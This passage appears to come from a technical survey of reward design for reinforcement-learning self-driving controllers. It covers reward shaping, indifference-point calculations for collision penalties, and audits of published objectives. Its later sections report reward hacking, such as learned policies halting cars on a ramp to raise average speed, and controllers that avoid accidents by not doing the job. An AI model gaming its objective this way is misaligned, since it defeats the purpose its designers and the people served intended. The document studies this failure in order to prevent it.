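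Ranking delay above lane-keeping may not help, because the result depends on how the engineer accounts for possible collisions. If the first rule compares probabilities, waiting still wins, since zero is less than one in a million and delay only breaks ties. If the first rule compares predicted trajectories, and neither way of passing is predicted to cause a collision, all three policies tie on that rule and the car pulls out at once. Treating any risk below 1 in 100,000 as no violation makes edging out the best policy, but it requires the kind of number that a ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

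### Requirements over time

Temporal logic states requirements about the order and timing of events. It uses operators such as $\mathbf{G}$ (always), $\mathbf{F}$ (eventually) and $\mathbf{U}$ (until). A specification for the van might be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{collision}\ \wedge\ (\neg\textit{passing}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{looked})\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}\,\textit{beyond van}$$

which means that the car never collides, does not start passing until it has looked, and eventually gets beyond the van. The designer must supply the formula, a way to detect each event in it and a model of how the surroundings can behave.

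Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, apply this approach to robots. In one example, an underwater vehicle must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, while avoiding coral reefs. Since the vehicle's next move depends on what it has already visited, they represent the task as an automaton, a machine whose state records progress. They treat the surroundings as an opponent and compute a strategy that completes the task whatever the opponent does. This guarantee is much stronger than good average performance, but it applies only to the behaviour that the model allows.

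If the model allows oncoming traffic that never stops, no strategy can guarantee that the car passes the van without a collision, so the computation finds none. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, the car can also satisfy the formula whether it takes 20 seconds or two hours to pass. Watanabe and colleagues add that writing correct specifications takes expertise, and that translating a formula into an automaton can produce an unmanageable number of states. The capture-the-flag experiment showed that checking someone else's formula is hard too.

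A true-or-false result gives a learner little indication of whether it is improving, so it helps to use a logic that returns a quantity. For the requirement "always stay at least 1 metre from the van", the quantity is $\min_t(d_t-1)$, where $d_t$ is the distance in metres at step $t$. It is positive when the car satisfies the requirement, and a learner can try to increase it. But it is the lowest value over the whole manoeuvre, while ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum of scores for single steps.

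### What a step-by-step reward cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which preferences over behaviour a sum of rewards can represent. They considered Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action, and possibly the next state, but not on history. A preference could be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. They proved that each of these types includes preferences that no Markov reward can capture.

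In a driving version of one such case, a car on an unmarked road meets oncoming traffic at two narrow points. It may pass on either side but must choose the same side both times, because drivers who saw its first choice will expect the same again. For left–left to score higher than left–right, passing on the left at the second point must earn more reward than passing on the right. For right–right to score higher than right–left, it must earn less, so no reward satisfies both conditions.

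The difficulty disappears if the state includes a record of which side the car chose first, because the reward at the second point can then depend on that choice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes clear that the restrictions found by Abel and colleagues concern rewards defined on the original state description. Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that constructs a suitable reward for a given environment and preference, or determines that none exists.

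Some objectives cannot be written as a reward even with a record of the past. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no Markov reward can make a random mixture of actions the only best policy, because if a mixture is optimal, so is each action in it. The policy of pulling out in one encounter out of 11 is such a mixture. A limit on expected collisions can make it the only best policy, but a weighted sum can at most make it tie with the alternatives.

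These results matter less for preventing accidents than they may seem to, because the expected number of collisions is a sum over steps, which a reward can represent exactly. But a learner may encounter too few collisions to learn from.

### Learning from events that almost never happen

Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. At 40 km/h, with ten decisions a second, that is one crash in roughly 750 million decisions. A learner scored only on such crashes would get almost no information from most of its experience, and even a crash would not show which earlier decisions had caused it. An untrained policy, by contrast, crashes constantly and almost never reaches its destination, so it may learn to stand still before it learns that driving can earn more reward.

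Designers therefore add reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour that they think leads to good outcomes. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous measure of risk, such as time to collision (TTC), the time left before two road users meet if neither changes course. A typical penalty is $-1/\text{TTC}$ whenever TTC falls below a threshold. The learner then loses reward for near misses and can learn from them without crashing.

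Shaping can also change which policy is best. Some designers reward speed or distance travelled, and Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car can collect such rewards while driving away from its destination. Potential-based shaping, which Abel and colleagues credit to Ng and colleagues, avoids this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ that gives every state a potential, a rough estimate of how promising it is, and rewards changes in the potential:

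$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

When these extra terms are added up over an episode, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the shaping terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This sum depends only on where the car started, so it is the same for every policy and cannot change which one is best.

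The condition about endings is easy to overlook. If the potential is 1 point for every 100 metres of route covered, and there is no discounting, a car that drives 3 km and then crashes has collected 30 points of shaping reward. The final step should subtract all 30. If the engineer leaves out that subtraction, the car keeps the 30 points even though it crashed. Potential-based shaping preserves any mistake in the original reward, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

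### One source of reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, asked whether driving needs much reward shaping. They began with Roach, an existing learned driver whose reward adds separate terms for speed, position and direction, with handwritten rules that set the desired speed and position. One term rewarded the car at every step for standing still at a red light. Because lights in the simulator stay red for much longer than green, the policy sometimes learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. A potential-based bonus could not have rewarded this, because a car that returns to the same state gains nothing from one.

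The replacement has a single source of reward:

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed during the step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 when the car follows a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and smaller when it does not. A collision or other major infraction ends the episode, so no further reward is possible. $T$ is an additional penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and zero for other endings.

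Jaeger and colleagues present ending the episode as a way to express hard constraints, but a collision still only loses the learner a finite amount of reward, which it can trade off against other rewards. Ignoring discounting, a collision at the start of a route loses the 100 available points plus a 1-point penalty, while a collision with 1% of the route remaining loses only 2 points. A designer who wanted every collision to count equally would need a larger penalty, but Jaeger and colleagues warn that, early in training, a large penalty can punish the car for starting to drive at all.

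Jaeger and colleagues tested the rewards in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a score out of 100 that multiplies route completion by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. When each update used 256 recorded steps, the policy trained with the Roach reward scored 34 and the one trained with the simple reward scored 21. With 1,024 steps, the Roach score fell to 2, because the policy got stuck not driving on many routes, while the simple reward's score rose to 38. They suggest that larger batches reduce the randomness that would otherwise help a policy escape a poor solution.

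Large batches allow training to be spread across many simulators. In CARLA, a week of training on 300 million steps with eight graphics processors produced a score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach as originally configured. A rule-based driver scored 73, but it was given the type of dangerous scenario in advance. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, 500 million steps of training produced a score of 90.6 among vehicles that react to the car, slightly below the best rule-based system's 92.1. All training and testing took place in simulation with perfect knowledge of the surroundings, and in CARLA the policy trained on the same towns and scenario types as the test.

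### Nine terms and a trillion steps

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weighted sum and instead increases the amount of practice through self-play, in which a policy learns by interacting with copies of itself. The simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map and controls all of them with one policy. At the start of each episode, it draws most of the reward weights at random for each road user. When choosing a road user's actions, the policy receives only that road user's weights. The population therefore includes cautious drivers, drivers who tend to run red lights and a few who will drive against the traffic.

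| Event | Score | Range of weight $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or destination | +1 | fixed |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −α | 0 to 1 |
| Exceeding a limit on acceleration or jerk | −α per limit, at each step | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane position and direction | small rewards and penalties over time | up to 0.025 |
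| Moving forwards faster than 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 per second | fixed |
| Reversing | −α per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Time spent moving | −0.000025 per second | fixed |

Training covered a trillion steps, equivalent to 1.6 billion km or 9,500 years of driving. It took under ten days on eight graphics processors and cost under $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million km. Most of that driving was uneventful. The algorithm discarded about 80% of the steps and kept those where an action had turned out noticeably better or worse than expected, which more than doubled training speed.

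The policy scored between 92 and 99 on three CARLA benchmarks and 93.8 on the nuPlan test, where CaRL scored 90.6, without training on scenarios from CARLA or nuPlan. The two studies' CARLA scores are not comparable because Jaeger and colleagues used a harder version with faster traffic. When every driver in Gigaflow had cautious weights, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, over three times the distance between police-reported crashes for human drivers. However, the other drivers were copies of the same cautious policy, and the researchers had removed the simulated noise in how vehicles respond.

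Training with this sum of nine terms worked well with batches of 256,000 steps, although Jaeger and colleagues argue that summing many terms prevents training at scale. The size of the shaping terms may explain the difference. Over the longest training episode, six minutes, the bonus for moving forwards adds up to at most 0.9 points, less than the reward for reaching one waypoint. In the Roach reward, by contrast, the points for standing still were large enough that standing still could compete with driving.

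A short reward can also leave much of the specification outside it, in the design of the simulator. At the discount rate used here, a goal reached a minute later is worth 18% less, so waiting at a long red light lowers the return. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights in training to 10 seconds or less, so that drivers with a high penalty for running them would never gain by doing so. To teach the policy to drive defensively, they also had up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

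### Successors in 2026

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward "minimalistic". Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in it and regard it as an example of laborious reward engineering. Their own reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They expected that a policy trained only on this reward might drive safely but strangely, for instance in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise identifies divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads.

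To prevent this, Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the self-play policy for departing from that model's choices. When tested among recorded human drivers, the policy caused a collision in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for a policy trained the same way without human data. However, it left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% for the other policy. The recorded drivers could not react to the car, so the test only partly shows how well the policy would drive alongside people.

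Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*) tried the self-play approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the result. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on at most 630 years of driving. Their two policies scored between 17 and 30 on the CARLA benchmarks, although the better one had about as many collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as Gigaflow's. Much of the gap between their scores and Gigaflow's came from leaving the route, getting stuck and breaking traffic rules.

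Some of those failures followed directly from the reward. The map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers gave no penalty for driving through either, and the policy generally stopped only when another vehicle was coming. They did penalise crossing the stop line at a red light, but that line spanned only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove round the end of the line. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a red-light violation differently. As far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet its policy ran very few of them, and they offer no explanation for the difference.

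## Testing the objective before training on it

Sisask and colleagues discovered that their stop lines were too short when they saw a trained policy drive round the end of them. Designers can catch some faults before training, because the objective has already been written. They can imagine a trip, calculate the score the objective would give it, and compare that score with what people would want.

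Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks of this kind in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. An objective that fails any of the first four is faulty. Failing any of the last four is a warning that it may be.

| | Check | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe shaping | Look for terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result, and find out whether they can change which policy is best |
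| 2 | Preferences | Score two trips that people would agree on how to rank, and see whether the formula ranks them the same way |
| 3 | Indifference point | Calculate the accident rate at which driving and not driving score the same, and compare it with a rate people accept |
| 4 | Loopholes | When a trained policy keeps misbehaving, find out whether the formula rewards it for doing so |
| 5 | Missing outcomes | List the results that people care about and the formula ignores |
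| 6 | Overlapping outcomes | Look for results that two terms both count |
| 7 | Trial and error | Ask whether anyone tuned the formula to make a particular learner perform better |
| 8 | Incomplete description | Write down the whole problem, including how episodes end, the length of a time step and the discounting |

Only the search for loopholes needs a trained policy. The other checks need the formula, its history, a description of the task and some arithmetic.

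### Ranking two trips

People find it hard to score a trip consistently, but they can often say at once which of two trips is better. Knox and colleagues chose a pair that people should agree on, in which one car stays parked and the other drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. An objective that scores the trip with the crash higher is faulty.

The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 fails this test. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress, plus a little for gaining speed, and deducts up to 2 points for being in the wrong lane. On the damage scale from 0 to 1 that Knox and colleagues describe, it deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car, as much as the car gains by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Knox and colleagues calculated that, on a 1 km route, a trip that ends in a crash scores 501 and staying parked scores 0.

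The same method can find problems in reward terms that look reasonable. Suppose a formula rewards the proportion of the route completed. One taxi service always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average half a point per trip, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service for their own commutes.

### Calculating the indifference point

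A formula can rank the crash below staying parked and still put far too low a price on it. To measure the price, Knox and colleagues add a successful trip and consider a gamble in which the car succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. The objective is indifferent between the gamble and staying parked when

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the total score of a trip. At that value of $p$, the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every trip that ends in a crash. If a full trip is $L$ km long, the distance driven per collision is

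$$D=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\right)L$$

Now take an objective that pays $r$ points per km, deducts $C$ for a collision and gives 0 for not driving. A successful trip scores $rL$, and one that ends in a crash scores $rL/2-C$. Putting these into the first equation gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{C-rL/2}{rL}=\frac{C}{rL}-\frac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{C}{r}$$

The car earns $rD$ points between collisions and loses $C$ in each collision, so it breaks even when $rD = C$. The trip length cancels, and the answer would be the same if the crash came a quarter of the way along.

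With a penalty of 100 per collision and a reward of 1 per km, a car that crashes once every 100 km therefore scores the same as one that stays parked. On 10 km trips, for example, a success scores 10 and a crash at the halfway point scores −95, so 9.5 successful trips offset one crash. Those trips cover 95 km, and the crashed one adds 5. If a trip is longer than 200 km, even a certain crash at the halfway point scores more than staying parked.

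A designer can also start from an acceptable crash rate and calculate the penalty it requires, which is $C=rD$. Knox and colleagues used American drivers aged 16 and 17 as a rough guide to what society tolerates, since the law lets them drive sober but not drunk. By their estimates, a drunk driver of that age crashes about once every 2,000 km. They estimate that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would crash about once every 75,000 km.

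| Standard | Distance per crash | Penalty needed at 1 point per km |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk driver aged 16–17 | about 2,000 km | about 2,000 |
| Sober driver aged 16–17 | about 75,000 km | about 75,000 |
| Average US driver | about 829,000 km | about 829,000 |

The indifference point does not predict how often the trained car will crash. A policy that has a collision every $D$ km scores $r-C/D$ per km, so a safer policy always scores higher if nothing else changes, but the gain may be tiny. With $r=1$ and $C=100$, a policy that crashes every 10,000 km scores 0.99 per km and one that crashes every million km scores 0.9999. If the formula also rewards speed, a learner could easily give up that hundredfold improvement in safety for a small gain in speed. With $C=829{,}000$, the same two policies score −81.9 and 0.17.

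Designers can price every outcome in money instead of choosing points, as Knox and colleagues suggest. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. With an invented value of $1 per kilometre of travel, driving and not driving score the same at one death every 11.6 million km. At 30 mph, the European Union's indicative limit for automated vehicles is about 40 times stricter. Passing this check does not show that a fleet is safe enough to deploy, because a trip can be worth its risk to the people who make it even when the vehicle is much more dangerous than others on the road.

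### The 2021 audit

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues and several from respected automated driving venues. They arbitrarily selected ten for close study and asked the researchers for missing details. A collision appeared to be impossible in one of the ten, which left nine objectives to measure.

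Seven of the nine reward functions scored the trip that ended in a crash above staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game and shouldn't be judged by road safety standards, but without it the count is still six of eight. Several gave the car points at every step for speed or progress and deducted comparatively few for a collision. One, published by Liang and colleagues in 2018, gave 60 points every tenth of a second at 60 km/h and deducted 100 for hitting a pedestrian. At that speed, the car regained the 100 points in less than two-tenths of a second.

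The two objectives that passed came from Isele and colleagues (2018), whose car crossed intersections, and Cai and colleagues (2019), whose car drove through crowds. Both deduct points as time passes, so even a parked car loses points until its time runs out.

| | Isele and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of trip | 20 m | 40 m |
| Score for success | 0.8 | −31.4 |
| Score for staying parked | −1 | −120 |
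| Score for a crash halfway | −10.1 | about −2,342 |
| Indifference point | one crash per 0.11 km | one crash per 1.02 km |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 as the crash score for the crowd-driving task, but only −2,342 fits both the reward formula and the result they report.)

Even the strictest of the nine objectives would give a higher score to driving than to staying parked for a policy that crashed up to about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

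These figures depend on many assumptions. Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route where they could not work out the real length, assumed good driving up to the crash, and ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. They expected other reasonable assumptions to leave the overall result unchanged, which is plausible given a 2,000-fold gap. The exact figures are less robust. Isele and colleagues allowed 20 seconds for an open intersection and 60 for one with blocked views. If only the time limit changes from 20 to 60 seconds, staying parked loses 3 points instead of 1, and the indifference point falls from about 110 metres per crash to 47. Researchers may have set the limit just to keep training manageable, but it can more than halve the distance per crash needed for driving to score better than staying parked.

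### Newer objectives

The objectives in the audit date from 2017 to 2020, and Knox and colleagues published the journal version of their study in 2023. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on later papers. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no framework for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, which they considered hard to apply by hand. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) classifies reward terms by purpose and by how often the learner receives them. One term is a small bonus for every step without a collision. A parked car also collects this bonus, so adding it changes the indifference point.

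Some newer objectives are simple enough to check directly if we ignore discounting and minor terms. The reward in *CaRL* gives 100 points for a complete route and deducts 1 for a collision. It fails the ranking test because a car that crashes halfway scores 49, while one that stays parked scores 0. The reward of Cornelisse and colleagues is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, so one collision cancels out one successful trip. In Gigaflow, the most cautious setting gives 1 point per waypoint and deducts 4 for a collision at 10 metres per second, so a collision at that speed cancels out about four waypoints.

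Yet Gigaflow's policy, with cautious weights, averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation, so a lenient indifference point does not necessarily make a policy crash often. This is probably because the policy gained almost nothing by colliding, so even a small penalty was enough to make avoiding collisions worthwhile. The size of the penalty matters more when taking a risk brings a benefit, such as a shorter delay, or when the controller must decide whether to set out at all. Human drivers sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather, but a controller that followed one of these objectives to the letter would set out in a storm even if it expected to crash within a few kilometres.

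Software can do some of the checking. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents a reward as an automaton and uses the verification program UPPAAL to check it together with a model of the vehicle. Designers state requirements, such as that no reward should increase after an unsafe situation occurs, and the program searches for a counterexample. They can then correct the reward before training starts. Designers must still think of the requirements, and the result applies only to the model of the vehicle.

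### Whether a heavy penalty stops the car

People usually defend a low collision penalty by arguing that a high one trains the car not to move. Early in training, a policy may crash every kilometre. With a penalty of 829,000, it would score −828,999 per km, while a parked car scores 0. Training would therefore favour stopping over driving this badly, and once stopped, the car would gather no more driving experience.

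Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or lower the penalty temporarily and raise it as the policy improves. They point out that no single lenient penalty suits all of training. A penalty of 100 would stop a car that crashes every 50 km, but it takes only 0.002 points per km from a car that crashes every 50,000 km. They regard the temporary reduction as reward shaping, which designers should keep separate from the true objective. Once the penalty reaches its full value, the best policy in training is again the best policy under the true objective.

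Knox and colleagues proposed this but left training on an objective that passes the first three checks to future work. Jaeger and colleagues' later warning about large penalties suggests that the training difficulty is real, but it does not make a crash every kilometre a reasonable goal. A designer who trains on a lenient formula can still write down the stricter one and use it to judge the resulting policy.

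### What else the checks found

Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly rewarded a particular way of driving as well as its results. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers studied closely, and none of those eight separated the driving-style terms from the true objective or discussed whether those terms could change the best policy. In the racing game, the researchers noticed that their cars took poor lines because the reward encouraged them to stay in the centre of the track.

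That was the only learned loophole Knox and colleagues mention from the papers. They suspect the designers had already found the worst ones by trial and error. To test a suspected loophole, a designer scores a recorded trip that contains the bad behaviour, then scores it again with that behaviour removed and as little else changed as possible. If the original scores higher, the formula probably encourages the behaviour.

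An outcome missing from the objective implicitly has a weight of zero. In *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System*, hard braking had zero weight unless there was a collision. Overlapping penalties can count the same outcome twice. A penalty for collisions and another for repair costs both count damage to the car, although only the first covers injuries and only the second covers wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and repairs, then dropping the repairs because the repair-cost penalty already includes them.

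All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the learner behaved satisfactorily. A reward that works for one algorithm after a short training run may not work for another algorithm or a longer run. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues later observed experts designing rewards and found evidence of this overfitting. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in its situation, whereas a learner maximises the total reward over an episode. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping terms, and for changing the true objective when designers see from a policy's behaviour that they had misunderstood what they wanted.

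Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discounting, time steps and the ways an episode could end. Without those details, an outsider cannot repeat the indifference calculation.

### Asking people to compare behaviours

A designer may not know what the people affected would prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for how well a formula agrees with a set of human comparisons. If $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the formula rank the same way, and $Q$ the number they rank in opposite ways, the score without ties is

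$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

The agreement score runs from −1 for complete disagreement between the objective's ranking and a person's to 1 for complete agreement, and a fuller version handles ties. In one example, the objective gives a successful drive 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash averages 4, so the objective ranks it above staying parked. If a person disagrees about that pair but agrees about the other five pairs of these four options, the agreement score is 0.67. That fairly good score conceals a disagreement about whether to accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

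Changing the crash score to −100 lowers the gamble's score to −1 and raises agreement to 1. But one crash in every 11 trips would still be acceptable under the formula. Comparisons can show how a formula weighs risk only if they include risks of the relevant size, and no pair of video clips can show someone the difference between a crash every 75,000 km and one every 800,000 km.

The score seems to help designers. In an experiment by Muslimani and colleagues with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, the success rate in choosing a reward that trained good policies was 41% higher with the score than without it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on weights chosen with the score landed on the target 63% of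 the time, compared with 20% for weights chosen without it. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants with the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

Inverse reward design looks for situations that the designer never considered. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the written reward $\tilde r$ as evidence about the reward the designer really wants, $r^*$. If $M$ is the environment the designer had in mind, Bayes' rule gives

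$$P(r^*\mid\tilde r,M)\ \propto\ P(\tilde r\mid r^*,M)\,P(r^*)$$

The first term on the right is large when training on $\tilde r$ in $M$ produces behaviour that is good according to $r^*$. Suppose a designer considered only dry roads. The same formula could have come from an objective that treats deep water as harmless or from one that treats it as disastrous. When the car meets a flooded road, its reward estimates therefore vary widely, so it plans a route that avoids the water. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this approach reduced the exploitation of faulty rewards in experiments, and the system can also ask people what they prefer in states it is unsure about.

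The method can thus identify situations for which the written formula gives little guidance. It cannot discover a concern that is missing from its list of possible objectives, so if none of them accounts for water, it will not register any uncertainty about the flooded road. It also assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, that designers tend to choose formulas that work well in the training environment. If a formula produces bad behaviour even there, the method's inferences from it will be wrong. Even when the method identifies an unfamiliar situation, a car on a motorway cannot always avoid it safely.

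Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, wanted a "driver's test", a short set of questions to establish whether a robot's objective agrees with a person's. They assume that both objectives are weighted sums of the same features. If the person prefers trip $A$ to trip $B$, the robot's weights $\mathbf w'$ must satisfy

$$\mathbf w'\cdot\bigl(\Phi(A)-\Phi(B)\bigr)>0$$

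where $\Phi$ adds up each feature over a trip. With distance and collisions as the only features, preferring to stay parked over driving 75,000 km with one collision requires $C>75{,}000\,r$. This is the indifference calculation again, in the form of a question. Each comparison rules out some weights, and many comparisons turn out to be redundant. In a grid world where a robot had to reach a goal and keep out of water, two questions were enough. Designers who test their own formula can read its weights and check the inequalities directly.

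Brown and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulator. With a simulated person whose objective they knew, the best tests classified every candidate correctly. One of those tests used only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. A test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate in a pilot study.

The exact guarantees apply to a robot that behaves optimally according to its objective, which a trained network may not do. Brown and colleagues proved that if testers can only watch what the robot does, no finite number of observations can establish exact agreement, because a policy that acts partly at random may choose correctly every time by chance. For example, a car that brakes for a pedestrian 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance of braking in all 100 of 100 trials.

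Comparisons also cover only the behaviours that somebody included. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward learned from data can have a low error on that data and still produce a poor policy, mainly because training leads the policy to situations unlike those in the data. A handwritten formula can have the same problem. The objective that awards 1 point per km, with a large enough penalty for collisions, ranks the crashed, parked and successful trips correctly, but it gives a car that drives safely in circles all day more points than a successful trip.

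## How a controller can meet its objective and defeat its purpose

The car that drives safely in circles all day scores well but never takes a passenger to a destination. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking when a controller learns it in training. Reward hacking has at least five causes, which leave different signs. The tests below need a trained controller or its records, unlike most of the checks that Knox and colleagues proposed.

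| Cause | Visible symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The objective leaves out an outcome that matters | Every scored measure improves while an unscored one gets worse | Record unscored outcomes as well, and see whether adding them changes which policy is best |
| A proxy parts from the outcome under strong optimisation | The proxy rises while the outcome gets worse, sometimes abruptly | Measure both for controllers of increasing capability |
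| The controller avoids accidents by not doing the job | Accidents and completed work fall together | Make the same controller stop early and see whether its score rises |
| Harm moves to people or events that nobody counts | The counted harm falls by more than the total | Count again over a wider area and more kinds of event |
| The simulator or the data contain an error that the policy exploits | Results look too good, or rest on odd states or a few records | Test in another simulator or dataset, and score an absurd policy for comparison |

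### Outcomes left out

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine faulty objectives in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes and an Atari game. They trained policies on each faulty objective, which they called the proxy reward, then scored the policies on a "true" reward representing what people wanted.

In one insulin-dosing task, the proxy reward measured only the patient's risk of dangerously low blood glucose, while the true reward measured the cost of treatment. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and insulin cost $0.32 a unit, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Larger networks lowered the risk further than smaller ones, but they used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall.

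Whether this was a failure depends on whose interests count. Pan and colleagues judged the result from the position of a patient who struggles to pay for insulin, but a doctor might well prefer the larger network's policy. Their epidemic example is open to a similar objection. The proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and a larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of infection.

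Designers therefore need to ask the people affected what belongs on the list before they can test for omissions. In transport, some omissions are easier to agree on. An aircraft system scored only on near collisions is not penalized for repeatedly reversing its advice to the pilot, and a robotaxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus adds to a collision count only if it hits someone.

### Average speed and the car on the ramp

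In the traffic simulation of Pan and colleagues, cars on a ramp try to merge onto a busy motorway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing when they get too close to the car in front. A learned policy sets each automated car's acceleration based on the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly ahead and behind. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy reward replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars, which seems equivalent.

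Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on this proxy. With small networks, the automated cars merged and slowed the motorway traffic slightly. With larger networks, the cars stopped on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the motorway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. Average commute time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck.

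A controller can meet its objective and still defeat its purpose. Suppose 19 cars are on a 3 km stretch of motorway and another is on the ramp.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 19 motorway cars | 90 km/h | 95 km/h |
| Speed of the ramp car | 70 km/h | 0 |
| Average speed | 89 km/h | 90.25 km/h |
| Average travel time, if the wait makes the ramp car's trip last ten minutes | 122 seconds | 138 seconds |

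A stopped car can lower the average speed by only a limited amount, because its speed cannot fall below zero, but its travel time can grow without limit. Average speed and travel time agree closely as measures while every car keeps moving. They diverge when training produces a policy that holds one car in place indefinitely for the benefit of the others.

For five of the nine proxies, Pan and colleagues found that the true reward fell as networks grew, and for four of those it fell abruptly. They also made policies more capable in other ways. When they let a traffic policy control acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the Atari game, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

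Four of the nine proxies, however, caused no such decline in more capable policies. One of the four rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks survived longer and so earned more of the game's ordinary points.

Checking whether a proxy correlates with the true reward does not catch every bad proxy. It would have caught the one for the merging cars, where the correlation was negative. In other cases the correlation was strongly positive, and optimising the proxy still lowered the true reward.

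A later theoretical paper about systems trained on human preferences, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), gives a simple way to describe the problem. It splits a faulty reward into two parts:

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$$

Here $q$ is what people want, $s$ is an irrelevant feature that happens to earn reward, and $\alpha$ is the weight on what people want. With $\alpha=0.8$, a policy with $q=0.9$ and $s=0$ scores 0.72, and a worse one with $q=0.7$ and $s=1$ scores 0.76. A weak learner that never finds the worse policy will settle on the better one. The paper also constructs a case in which training lowers the true rate of acceptable results, even though the reward had seemed to predict that rate well.

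### Scoring higher by stopping

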